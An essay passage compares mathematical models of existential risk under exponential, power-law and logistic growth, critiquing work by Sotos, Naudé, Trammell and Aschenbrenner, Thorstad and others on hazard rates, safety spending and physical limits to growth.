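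Under a power law in time with exponent k, the same error multiplies the date instead. Once E has grown many times over, cumulative risk is nearly proportional to P·T^(k+1). If P falls to a tenth, T must therefore rise by a factor of 10^(1/(k+1)) to reach the same risk. That factor is 3.2 for linear growth and 2.2 for quadratic. The early steps in the table are larger, at 3.8 and 3.0, because E has not yet grown much by the median date in the starting case. With no growth (k = 0), T rises by the full factor of ten.

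Under exponential growth, an estimate of P can therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still place the end of civilization in roughly the right half-millennium. Under linear growth, the same error turns an estimated lifetime of a few centuries into one of more than three thousand years. But if P is large enough to give the shorter of Sotos's lifetimes, the growth law hardly matters, because civilization ends before the curves diverge much.

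### When the hazards add up to certainty

A median does not determine the chance of surviving forever, which is above zero only if the hazard rate has a finite sum over all future time. The sum is finite for a hazard that falls as 1/t² but not for one that falls as 1/t.

A hazard of c/t, with c a constant, adds 0.693c to the cumulative hazard between years 100 and 200, and another 0.693c between years 200 and 400. Every later doubling adds the same amount, so the total has no limit. A hazard of c/t² adds 0.005c between years 100 and 200, and each later doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the total after year 100 is only 0.01c.

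In Sotos's model the hazard is E times P, so the faster E grows, the faster P must fall for civilization to have a lasting chance. If E grows linearly and P falls as 1/t², the hazard falls as 1/t, and catastrophe is still certain. A fall as 1/t³ would be fast enough. If E grows exponentially, no power of time is fast enough. P must then fall exponentially too, and in general at a higher rate than E grows. The growth law therefore determines how quickly people must become less dangerous or their safeguards must improve.

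Writers on nuclear war often skip this condition. Naudé claims that as long as the probability of nuclear weapon use is above zero, humanity's chance of survival approaches zero over time. His conclusion depends on using the same p every year in his formula, (1 − p)^T. The yearly probability can stay above zero forever and still leave good odds of survival. *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022) quotes an example from Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of nuclear war is 1 percent this year and each year's probability is 80 percent of the previous year's, the total probability over all time is about 5 percent. If it halved every year, the total would be 2 percent.

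"Any lasting hazard is enough" is therefore true if "lasting" means that the hazard never drops below some fixed floor. The level of that floor matters a great deal in practice. A hazard of one in a million a year gives a median lifetime of 693,000 years, and mammal species typically last about a million years without any technology. Eventual extinction is certain in that range, but this is normal for a species. Technology makes it a special problem only if it raises the floor a great deal.

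### Objections to the numbers

In *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2022) objects to treating each year's risk of nuclear war as independent and constant, because the likelihood of war depends partly on probabilities that affect one another. He argues that war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that leaders who are frightened once may behave better afterwards. He recalls that in 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". The arithmetic in such arguments is also sometimes wrong. In an example Nye takes from the debate, a 1 percent chance of war in 40 years becomes 99 percent after 8,000 years, but at a constant rate the correct figure is 87 percent.

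Nye is right that the past can change the odds, but this doesn't refute Hellman, who could answer that a scare lowers the hazard only until people forget it. If the hazard keeps returning to its old level, its sum over time is still infinite, so Nye's objection succeeds only if the lessons accumulate.

The most obvious objection to Sotos is that P is a guess. He replies that he used optimistic values and still got short lifetimes. But without any record of people who could have ended civilization, no one can tell how optimistic a value is. Putting a single best guess into the formula also overstates the danger over long periods. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent a year. The average is about half a percent, and a civilization with that hazard has an 8 percent chance of lasting 500 years. The correct answer is 48 percent, because almost every civilization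 with the lower hazard lasts that long.

The entities may not be independent, either. If such a pathogen is biologically impossible, all 180,000 would fail together, a problem that also applies to Shovelain and Turchin's agents. Sotos's formula can account for conspirators by counting people who would act together as one entity, which lowers E, but it has no similar adjustment for a shared obstacle. Dependence can also make attacks more likely, as when one attack inspires others. Bostrom expects this after a first attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, because everyone would then have the idea in mind.

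Authorship also does not imply capability, since someone can publish five papers on genetic techniques by studying crop diseases and have no idea how to make a pandemic. Esvelt's estimate of 30,000 people with the relevant skills would lengthen Sotos's lifetimes sixfold, and his other estimate, that nobody had access to a credible pandemic weapon in 2021, would set today's E to zero. Sotos answers that he is describing power that biotechnology may soon give, possibly to millions of people. The five-paper threshold does exclude people who appear on only one author list. But his count measures how many people work in a field, and it becomes a count of people who could cause a pandemic only if the technology first makes the hard parts easy. Trials of who can carry out such work are better evidence on that than publication counts.

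The objection that P is a guess weakens the dates the most. None of the objections affects the mathematics, and a weaker form of Sotos's general point still holds: if a great many people ever have this power, each of them has to be extraordinarily unlikely to use it.

### Industrialization as a Great Filter

The economist Naudé makes a much broader claim in a discussion paper for the IZA network of labour economists. He argues that the Industrial Revolution is the Great Filter, because it was very unlikely to happen and it set off growth that will destroy the civilization that achieved it. He expects economic growth to stop within 400 years and humanity to last no more than about 13,000 years.

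Naudé starts from the astrophysicist Brandon Carter's "hard steps" model. If intelligent life requires k unlikely steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to t^k. This is a power law in time, but it describes a probability rather than a level of technology. On planets that succeed, the last step tends to come late, on average with 1/(k+1) of the available time left. Naudé applies the model to economic history. His six steps are a large enough population, enough knowledge, a shift to smaller and better-educated families, supportive institutions, a culture that puts science to use, and cheap energy. He infers from how late industrialization came that humanity is near its end.

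The inference needs a deadline. Carter's deadline is the point, about a billion years from now, when the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable. Industrialization has no comparable known deadline, unless one assumes in advance that humanity will soon die out. Even if the 300,000 years of human history were six sevenths of the time available, another 50,000 years would remain, almost four times Naudé's upper limit.

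The data don't support six steps either. When Naudé fits the formula to estimates of world output from year 1 to 1700, he gets an exponent of 0.6, which would mean about one step. He keeps six steps and recalculates the historical output figures to fit, so the new figures can't be evidence for the assumption that produced them. Carter's formula also gives the probability of completing the steps, and there is no obvious reason why the size of the economy should follow it.

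Naudé also compares growth since 1700 to a tumour, which kills once it reaches about a kilogram. He has no such figure for the economy. The closest is the Global Footprint Network's estimate that humanity uses 1.7 times what the biosphere renews each year. By that measure, humanity passed the limit in the 1970s, and the economy has kept growing for the half century since. People may be using up stocks that will eventually run out, but this limit is very different from the size at which a tumour kills.

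Two of his forecasts use no information about industry or its dangers. One is the Doomsday Argument, which treats people alive today as a random sample of everyone who will ever live. About 117 billion people have been born so far, so there is an even chance that at most another 117 billion will follow. That would take 873 years at 134 million births a year, or about 3,500 if birth rates fall as some demographers expect. The other forecast, from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, treats the present as a random moment in the life of industrial society. The time remaining is then, with 95 percent confidence, between 1/39 and 39 times the 326 years since 1700, or 8 to about 12,700 years. Gott himself arrived at an upper limit of 7.8 million years only because he counted from the origin of the human species.

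The argument from waste heat, which Naudé takes from the physicist Tom Murphy, is much better supported. All the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. People use about 18 terawatts today. If that grew by 2.3 percent a year, the oceans would reach boiling point in about 414 years, even if all the energy were clean. Naudé gives roughly the same date for economic growth of 1.8 percent a year, but boiling would take more than 500 years if energy use grew at that rate.

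Physics rules out centuries more of exponential growth in energy use on Earth. But people would feel the heat and run short of places to put solar panels long before the oceans boiled, and Murphy expects practical obstacles to end the growth first, so this limit doesn't imply that civilization ends. When the oceans would boil also depends on the growth law. If energy use kept rising by the same number of terawatts each year as it does now, they would take about 530,000 years to boil.

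## The view that growth can bring risk down in time

Sotos holds the danger constant, and Shovelain and Turchin let it grow. Neither model allows new technology to make civilization safer. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner think it could. Vaccines make people less vulnerable to plagues, and advances in game theory may make nuclear war less likely. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." If technology as a whole eventually lowers the hazard rate, faster progress gets civilization through the dangerous period sooner, while a civilization that stops halfway stays in danger.

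Aschenbrenner drafted the first model in 2019 and 2020. By December 2024 he and Trammell had replaced it with a different one, and they released another version in December 2025.

### Time spent at each level of technology

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard rate, δ(A), depends only on the level of technology, A. One level might include both a widespread ability to engineer pathogens and an easy way to detect new diseases, and δ(A) is the net effect of everything people can do at that level. Technology in the model rises without limit, so civilization passes through every level once.

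One can add up cumulative risk X level by level, much as Ord adds up the time needed to reach a given height. Multiplying the time that each small gain dA takes by the hazard at that level gives the risk of the step, and the steps from today's level to infinity add up to

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Suppose the hazard is 0.5 percent a year over some range of technology levels, and civilization takes 40 years to cross that range. The crossing adds 0.2 to X. If progress is twice as fast, the crossing takes 20 years and adds 0.1.

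Speeding up progress through any range of levels therefore lowers X if X is finite. This holds even where the hazard is rising, although people living at the time would notice only that the danger was arriving sooner. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that, but a permanent one can make X finite.

Stopping growth is the worst option in this model, because the hazard then stays constant forever and catastrophe is certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

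None of this shows that advanced technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that, on this model alone, anyone who speeds up progress to reduce risk is acting on "blind hope".

### What a falling hazard requires of each growth law

Suppose the hope is justified, and the hazard falls as a power of technology:

δ(A) = δ₀·A^(−ε)

A is 1 today, δ₀ is today's hazard, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly progress reduces it. If ε is 0.5, technology has to quadruple to halve the hazard.

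Under exponential growth at rate g, dA/dt equals g·A. The integral becomes

X = ∫ δ₀·A^(−ε−1)/g dA = δ₀/(g·ε)

This is finite for every ε above zero, however small.

For a power law in time with exponent k, let A = (1 + g·t/k)^k, which also starts out growing at rate g. The hazard in year t is then δ₀·(1 + g·t/k)^(−k·ε). By the test for finite sums, it adds up to a finite total only if k·ε is greater than 1, and the total is

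X = δ₀·k / (g·(k·ε − 1))

Let the hazard start at 0.1 percent a year and growth at 2 percent, with ε = 0.5. The chances of survival are:

| Growth of technology | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | under 0.01% | almost 0 | 0 |
| Power law in time, k = 1 | 70% | 27% | almost 0 | 0 |
| Power law in time, k = 2 | 79% | 63% | 40% | 0 |
| Power law in time, k = 4 | 85% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
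| Exponential | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Over a single millennium, the big difference is between growth and no growth. Even linear growth nearly doubles the chance of survival. The growth law matters more in the last column, which shows the chance of surviving forever. That chance is zero for k = 2 and good for k = 4, though half of all civilizations on the k = 2 path survive for 100,000 years.

Survival is also more likely under exponential growth than under a power law if technology turns out to reduce risk only weakly. With ε = 0.1, exponential growth still gives a 61 percent chance of surviving forever, while a power law in time would need an exponent above 10 to give any chance.

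In the growth equation dA/dt = c·A^φ, k equals 1/(1 − φ), so the same condition for survival to be possible becomes φ + ε > 1. The less existing technology helps to produce new technology, the more each advance has to reduce the hazard. Hyperbolic growth, with φ above 1, meets the condition even if technology provides no protection, but only because technology passes through every level in the finite time before the singularity.

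### Safety that improves on a fixed schedule

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster growth removes all chance of survival. The hazard is A·x, where A is the level of technology and x = (1 + t)^(−2) represents policies and tools that improve with time, however fast the rest of technology moves. If A is (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k−2), and its sum over all time, X, is 1/(1 − k) for k below 1. With no growth (k = 0), X is 1 and the chance of surviving forever is 37 percent. With k = 0.5, X is 2 and the chance drops to 14 percent. From k = 1 upwards, and under exponential growth, X is infinite, as it is in Sotos's model when E grows too fast for the fall in P to offset.

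So the growth laws rank in the reverse of their order in the table. Which ranking is right depends on what makes the world safer. Better vaccines come from the same laboratories as other technology, so they arrive sooner if those laboratories work faster. But rivals may need ten years to negotiate a treaty however fast technology advances.

People might also speed up the vaccine without speeding up everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace of progress. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly suggests that prioritizing protective technology for a few years could be valuable if transformative AI is near. The claim that acceleration lowers risk applies only to balanced acceleration, in which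 everything that affects the hazard arrives sooner by the same amount.

### How wealth could pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer to the charge of blind hope is that richer people will choose to be safer. In their policy model, A is the most that people could consume, x is the share that they do consume, and the hazard is

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. People give up the remaining share, 1 − x, by banning risky products or paying for protection such as pandemic monitoring. Since α is above zero, new technology always makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. The exponent β measures how well sacrifices work. With β = 2, halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter.

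They also assume that β is greater than α. Because actual consumption C equals A·x, the hazard equals δ̄·A^(α−β)·C^β. If a society kept its consumption constant and put all further gains into safety, the hazard would therefore fall.

A planner chooses x at every moment to maximize expected well-being from consumption, and may care very little about the distant future. The choice depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ = 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about a third as much once consumption has doubled. At first people are poor enough that the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard grows at α times the growth rate. Later an extra dollar adds little to well-being while a catastrophe would destroy a great deal, so the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Economists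 call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve. The best-known version concerns pollution, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner call theirs the "existential risk Kuznets curve".

In their simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year, with α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5. Year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard reaches 0.1 percent a year in 2024, peaks at a little under 0.2 percent around 2049, and then declines, in the long run by 0.4 percent a year. As of 2024, the chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent. The authors chose some of the values to match an existing guess at today's hazard and others to make the graph clear, so these figures are not forecasts.

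They then suppose that technology suddenly leaps ten years ahead in 2024. The hazard rises from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, but the chance of long-run survival also rises, from 65 to 65.7 percent. Both the direction and the small size of the change in survival are surprising.

Survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard falls as 1/t, which is too slow for survival, and below 1 it levels off at a positive value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic estimates of γ that are above 1.

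The growth law matters here too. When γ is above 1, the hazard in the long run falls as A^(−ε), with

ε = (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

The simulation's values give ε = 0.2, so a power law in time needs an exponent above 5 to avoid eventual catastrophe being certain. With k = 4, it is certain even under a perfect planner. (The 2024 text has α − β in the condition for the exponent, which must be a misprint, since it would make the threshold negative.)

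How demanding this is depends on how much safety costs. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would lower the risk of existential catastrophe over ten years from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. That implies a β of at least 87. If that value held at every level of spending, ε would be about 0.49 and the threshold for k would drop to just over 2. The result is nearly the same in a variant of the model where people add independent safeguards and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. Each further safeguard multiplies the risk by the same fraction, so reducing risk stays cheap.

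### Danger in the step itself

The distinction between state risks and transition risks goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk lasts as long as a dangerous condition does, such as having a stockpile of warheads, while a transition risk comes from carrying out a particular step, such as an experiment with a new virus. Faster progress shortens a state risk, but it may only bring a transition risk forward.

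To include both, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress:

δ = δ̄·A^α·(dA/dt)^ζ·x^β

If ζ (zeta) is 0, all risk is state risk. Otherwise ζ shows whether running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them in sequence. Leave policy aside by setting x to 1. Adding up the hazard level by level then gives

X = ∫ δ̄·A^α·(dA/dt)^(ζ−1) dA

and speed drops out if ζ is 1. Faster progress lowers X if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1.

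The economist Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model is the case where ζ is 1 and α is −1. A given percentage increase in technology then carries the same risk whether it takes a year or a century. If each doubling of technology adds 0.01 to X, half of all civilizations are gone after 69 doublings, which take about 2,400 years at 2 percent exponential growth. A power law in time that starts at the same growth rate takes 33 million years if k is 4 and 2.7 trillion years if k is 2. In all three cases, catastrophe is certain if growth never stops, but there is no further risk once it does.

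Jones finds that a planner with γ above 1 would stop. With the numbers above and γ = 1.5, the planner stops when consumption is about 1,270 times the level at which life is barely worth living. The discount rate makes no difference, because it shrinks the gains from further growth and the loss from extinction equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this result depends on ζ being exactly 1. If ζ is even slightly above 1, slow enough growth carries almost no risk per step, so there is never a reason to stop completely. If ζ is slightly below 1, a sudden enough jump also carries almost no risk.

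Under transition risk, power-law growth can also be safer than exponential growth. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the square of the percentage growth rate (ζ = 2 and α = −2) and starts at 0.1 percent a year with 2 percent growth. Exponential growth keeps the percentage rate constant, so the hazard never falls and catastrophe is eventually certain. Under a power law in time, the percentage rate falls roughly as 1/t and the hazard as 1/t², so the chance of surviving forever is 90 percent for k = 2 and 82 percent for k = 4.

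The result changes again if the planner can also buy safety. Once the planner is making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk unless ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. But the formula assumes that one sacrifice protects against all the experiments under way at the time. That is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory needs. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the effect of acceleration on transition risk remains ambiguous.

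This ambiguity is more prominent in the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. In the 2024 abstract, they say that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or acceleration is itself dangerous. They now write about the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk, which they expect to be positive and possibly high. Growing more slowly than that gives up both safety and consumption. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes their explanation that this rate can be finite because faster growth may reduce state risk but increase transition risk.

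Suppose, for example, that at 2 percent growth state risk adds 0.1 to X and transition risk adds 0.025. If doubling the growth rate halves state risk and doubles transition risk, the total falls from 0.125 to 0.1 at 4 percent growth and returns to 0.125 at 8 percent. The blog post's conclusion that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely when some danger already exists is therefore too strong. It holds only when growth is below the rate that minimizes total risk, and nobody has measured that rate.

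Papers on AI from late 2026 use the same distinction but reach a different view of stopping. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the hazard of operating a model from the hazard of advancing to a stronger one. Slower development means more months at each level of capability, which adds state risk, while the risk of each step depends on its size. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats slower research the same way. But in these models, researchers keep learning how to make AI safe even when capability stops advancing.

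In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and one year of safety research cuts every later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been. A one-year pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 39 percent, plus whatever risk builds up during the pause. Even a permanent pause would not make catastrophe certain. If research stayed this productive forever, the hazard would fall by about 8 percent a month, and all the remaining risk would add up to less than one year's risk at the starting rate.

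The 75 percent figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides. Whatever the true numbers are, the conclusion that "stagnation is fatal" follows only if safety stagnates too.

### Is there a time of perils?

The astronomer Carl Sagan and others have argued that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a single dangerous period that ends in either disaster or lasting safety. Whether they are right affects how much reducing risk now would protect the distant future. If the risk of extinction were 20 percent in every century, humanity could expect to survive four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five, but it would be worth far more if the danger ended after this century.

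The philosopher David Thorstad uses this reasoning to challenge the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and he thinks that believers in a time of perils have done little to defend their view. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about his paper, he considers the Kuznets curve their best argument. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology, such as engineered viruses, which a society would not eliminate by consuming less.

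Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their current model is robust to this criticism. This is partly true, because technology now raises the hazard directly. But the hazard can fall later only because they assume that β is greater than α. If it isn't, new technology adds danger at least as fast as it adds resources for protection, and nothing short of giving up consumption altogether prevents a catastrophe. They set this case aside because civilization would be lost whatever the growth rate. That is a good reason to study the case where β is greater than α, but it isn't evidence that β is greater. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of β is some evidence, though it rests on educated guesses about the effect of the first $400 billion.

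The 2020 draft also drew criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum for depending on a particular formula, in which the hazard rose with a power of consumption and fell with a power of the resources devoted to safety. Aschenbrenner himself warned that for some exponents it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe. The 2024 version partly answers this objection with proofs that cover a much wider class of formulas, but all of these formulas still let the hazard approach zero if people sacrifice enough. If spending could not remove some fixed yearly risk, however small, the chance of surviving forever would be zero.

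Another objection, raised by a commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, is that if today's risk is low and the peak ahead is very high, it may be better to stop growing than to cross the peak. Suppose the hazard is now 0.01 percent a year and crossing the peak adds 2 to X, after which the world is safe. Growth then gives a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. Stagnation gives no chance of that, but it makes survival more likely for the first 20,000 years, and a society that stops growing can always start again once it knows more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about whether a catastrophe ever happens, so someone who cares mainly about the next few thousand years could accept it and still want to stop growth.

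### When governments fall short

The Kuznets curve also depends on somebody doing the planner's job. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, gives three reasons why governments and firms spend too little on survival. Future people have the most to lose but cannot vote or pay. Every country benefits when one country makes the world safer, so each has a reason to wait for the others. And companies earn more from new capabilities than from defences, whose benefits go largely to rivals and later generations.

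The figures fit this diagnosis. Leigh cites a calculation by Jones that it would be worth spending more than 8 percent of economic output a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations counted for nothing. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly one part in 700,000 of global consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly underestimates the true sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters. Ord's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of many thousands to match Jones's figure.

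Rivalry is harder to fix than underspending on safety, because getting richer may not reduce it. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the 2019 draft, argues that states build dangerous weapons out of fear of being conquered, and will do so however much they consume. This is close to Schmachtenberger's argument about competitors who would lose out by holding back. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can make disaster more or less likely, depending on which side of a threshold the firms are on. The outcome depends on the competitors' incentives, and no single planner weighs the risks for everyone.

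Policy can also come too late. Growiec and Prettner (2025) accept in *The Economics of p(doom)* that people who notice a growing danger tend to put more effort into safety. But if a powerful AI system's values become fixed before anyone realizes that growth is raising the risk, that response may never come.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result, and their fixed-schedule example shows how. They answer that policy can be imperfect today as long as it eventually starts balancing consumption against safety. In their view, slower growth is safer only if policy fails so badly and for so long that the failure outweighs everything wealth would otherwise do for safety. They add that their argument doesn't support opposing regulation of dangerous technology, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

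## The view that progress levels off

In Shovelain and Turchin's model and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, growth can continue forever. Other writers think that technology will reach a limit. If they are right, neither an exponential nor a power law in time describes the long run, and the endless growth that the argument about finite systems depends on will not happen.

### Limits from physics

The best-known limits on technological progress concern computing. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. Any physical system needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and that time shrinks as its energy rises. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Converting the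 whole kilogram into energy would give 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. The computer's entropy, which reflects how many different states its matter can be in, limits its memory to about 10^31 bits.

Laptops at the time managed about 10^10 operations a second, roughly 40 orders of magnitude below the limit. Closing that gap would take 133 doublings, or 266 years at one doubling every two years. Lloyd puts it at 250 years and thinks it highly unlikely that Moore's law will last that long. His "ultimate laptop" would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, and clearing its errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. But the limit for more modest hardware is only a little closer. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit per atomic nucleus could perform 10^40 operations a second, which laptops would reach in about 200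 years at the pace of Moore's law.

Using more matter wouldn't sustain exponential growth in computing for long either. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman consider a civilization that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to convert matter into radiation and beam the energy home. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, most distant matter will eventually be out of reach, and the civilization can collect at most 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The same expansion sets a minimum temperature, and therefore a minimum energy per bit. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years in any civilization. Starting from a single bit and doubling every 18 months gives a similar figure, since reaching the limit takes 399 doublings, or just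 under 600 years.

A kilogram of matter is thus enough for about 250 years of doubling, and everything within reach for about 600. Growth that follows a power law in time would approach the same limits far more slowly. Suppose computing power starts out growing as fast as under Moore's law, but rises as the fourth power of time. It would then take about 115 billion years, eight times the age of the universe, to grow by a factor of 10^40. Physical limits rule out endless growth of either kind, but only exponential growth would reach them within centuries.

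It is also hard to predict from these limits what engineers will achieve. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, notes that engineers have circumvented some earlier limits, but also suggests that the difficulties of new technologies may be signs of limits nobody has discovered yet.

### Vinding's case for slowing growth

In *The future of growth*, the writer Magnus Vinding (2017) extends the argument to energy and the economy. He adopts Tom Murphy's assumption that energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century. At that rate, people would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,350 years and that of every star in the galaxy in about 2,500. Fusion wouldn't help, because any power source that kept up with demand would have to outshine the Sun after 1,400 years.

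For the economy, Vinding uses a calculation by Robin Hanson. If world output kept doubling every 15 years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years, but the galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. After three thousand years, each atom would have to support as much output as the average person produces today. Hanson thinks the economy may soon switch to doubling about every two weeks. Vinding points out that growth would then reach its limits within a century or two.

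He concludes that percentage growth must fall to nearly zero "very soon on a cosmic timescale" and may already have peaked. The world economy grew by about 6 percent a year in 1965, but by about 3 percent a year after three more doublings. Before then, growth had always sped up over three doublings. He treats this as tentative evidence and does not rule out another acceleration.

Falling percentage growth is evidence against a continuing exponential but not evidence for a plateau, because the figures fit both a power law and a logistic curve. Under a power law in time with an exponent of 3, the growth rate halves each time output rises eightfold, and output has no ceiling. A logistic curve also gives 6 percent growth at the start and 3 percent after three doublings if its ceiling is 15 times the output of 1965. Output would by then be more than half the ceiling.

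Caspar Oesterheld objected that earlier predictions of limits often failed. Vinding replies that those predictions relied on doubtful estimates of food and resources, while his rely on well-tested physics. He also considers whether economic value might depend on the number of possible arrangements of matter, which is vastly larger than the number of atoms. He doubts it, because people pay for actual songs and films rather than possible ones, and every economy needs energy. His argument seems right for exponential growth over thousands of years, but we can't infer from it what will happen this century.

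### Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth

Thorstad, the critic of the time-of-perils argument, considers a much nearer period in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He examines the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it.

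One argument for this view is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Another is that bottlenecks limit overall gains. If a tenth of a program's running time cannot be reduced, the program can become at most ten times faster. Physical constraints and high costs also slow progress. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars.

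His remaining reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

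However, the comparison depends on the unit. In chess, Elo ratings measure playing strength on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent.

Most of Thorstad's reasons also support slower growth rather than a ceiling. If ideas keep getting harder to find, φ in the growth equation is lower, but technology can still grow without limit. Only a permanent bottleneck or a physical limit would stop that growth. Thorstad claims only that defenders of an intelligence explosion haven't justified the growth they assume, not that an explosion is impossible.

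His example of growth that did slow is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model extended the trend along a hyperbola, which gave an infinite population by 2026. In the United Nations projection he cites, population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

If A starts at 1, the logistic equation with ceiling K, dA/dt = c·A·(1 − A/K), has the solution

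A = K / (1 + (K − 1)·e^(−ct))

Absolute growth is fastest at the midpoint, when A = K/2. Before then, a forecaster can measure c fairly well but learns very little about K. The table compares two logistic curves and an exponential, with c chosen so that all three agree in year 100.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 (c = 0.0206) | Ceiling of 1,000 (c = 0.0200) | No ceiling (c = 0.0199) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.75 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
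| 100 | 7.34 | 7.34 | 7.34 |
| 200 | 38 | 52 | 54 |
| 300 | 83 | 288 | 396 |
| 400 | 97 | 749 | 2,906 |

The curves differ by less than 2 percent for a century, which is smaller than the error in most records of technology. Yet one of them eventually levels off ten times higher than another, and the exponential never levels off.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* why the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Such data contain plenty of information about the growth term, c·A, but almost none about the braking term, 1 − A/K. After the midpoint, the reverse is true. Even perfect early data may not help, because the true curve may not be logistic. Their example is a process that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then starts to slow. Infinitely many error-free measurements from before that point would fit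 every higher ceiling equally well.

The same problem arises when a new technology spreads. The first users are often enthusiasts, and their behaviour may be no help in predicting how many ordinary people will adopt the technology.

Forecasters have often predicted that growth would level off earlier than it did. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, while a growing number of papers predicted an imminent peak. In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper predicted a total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

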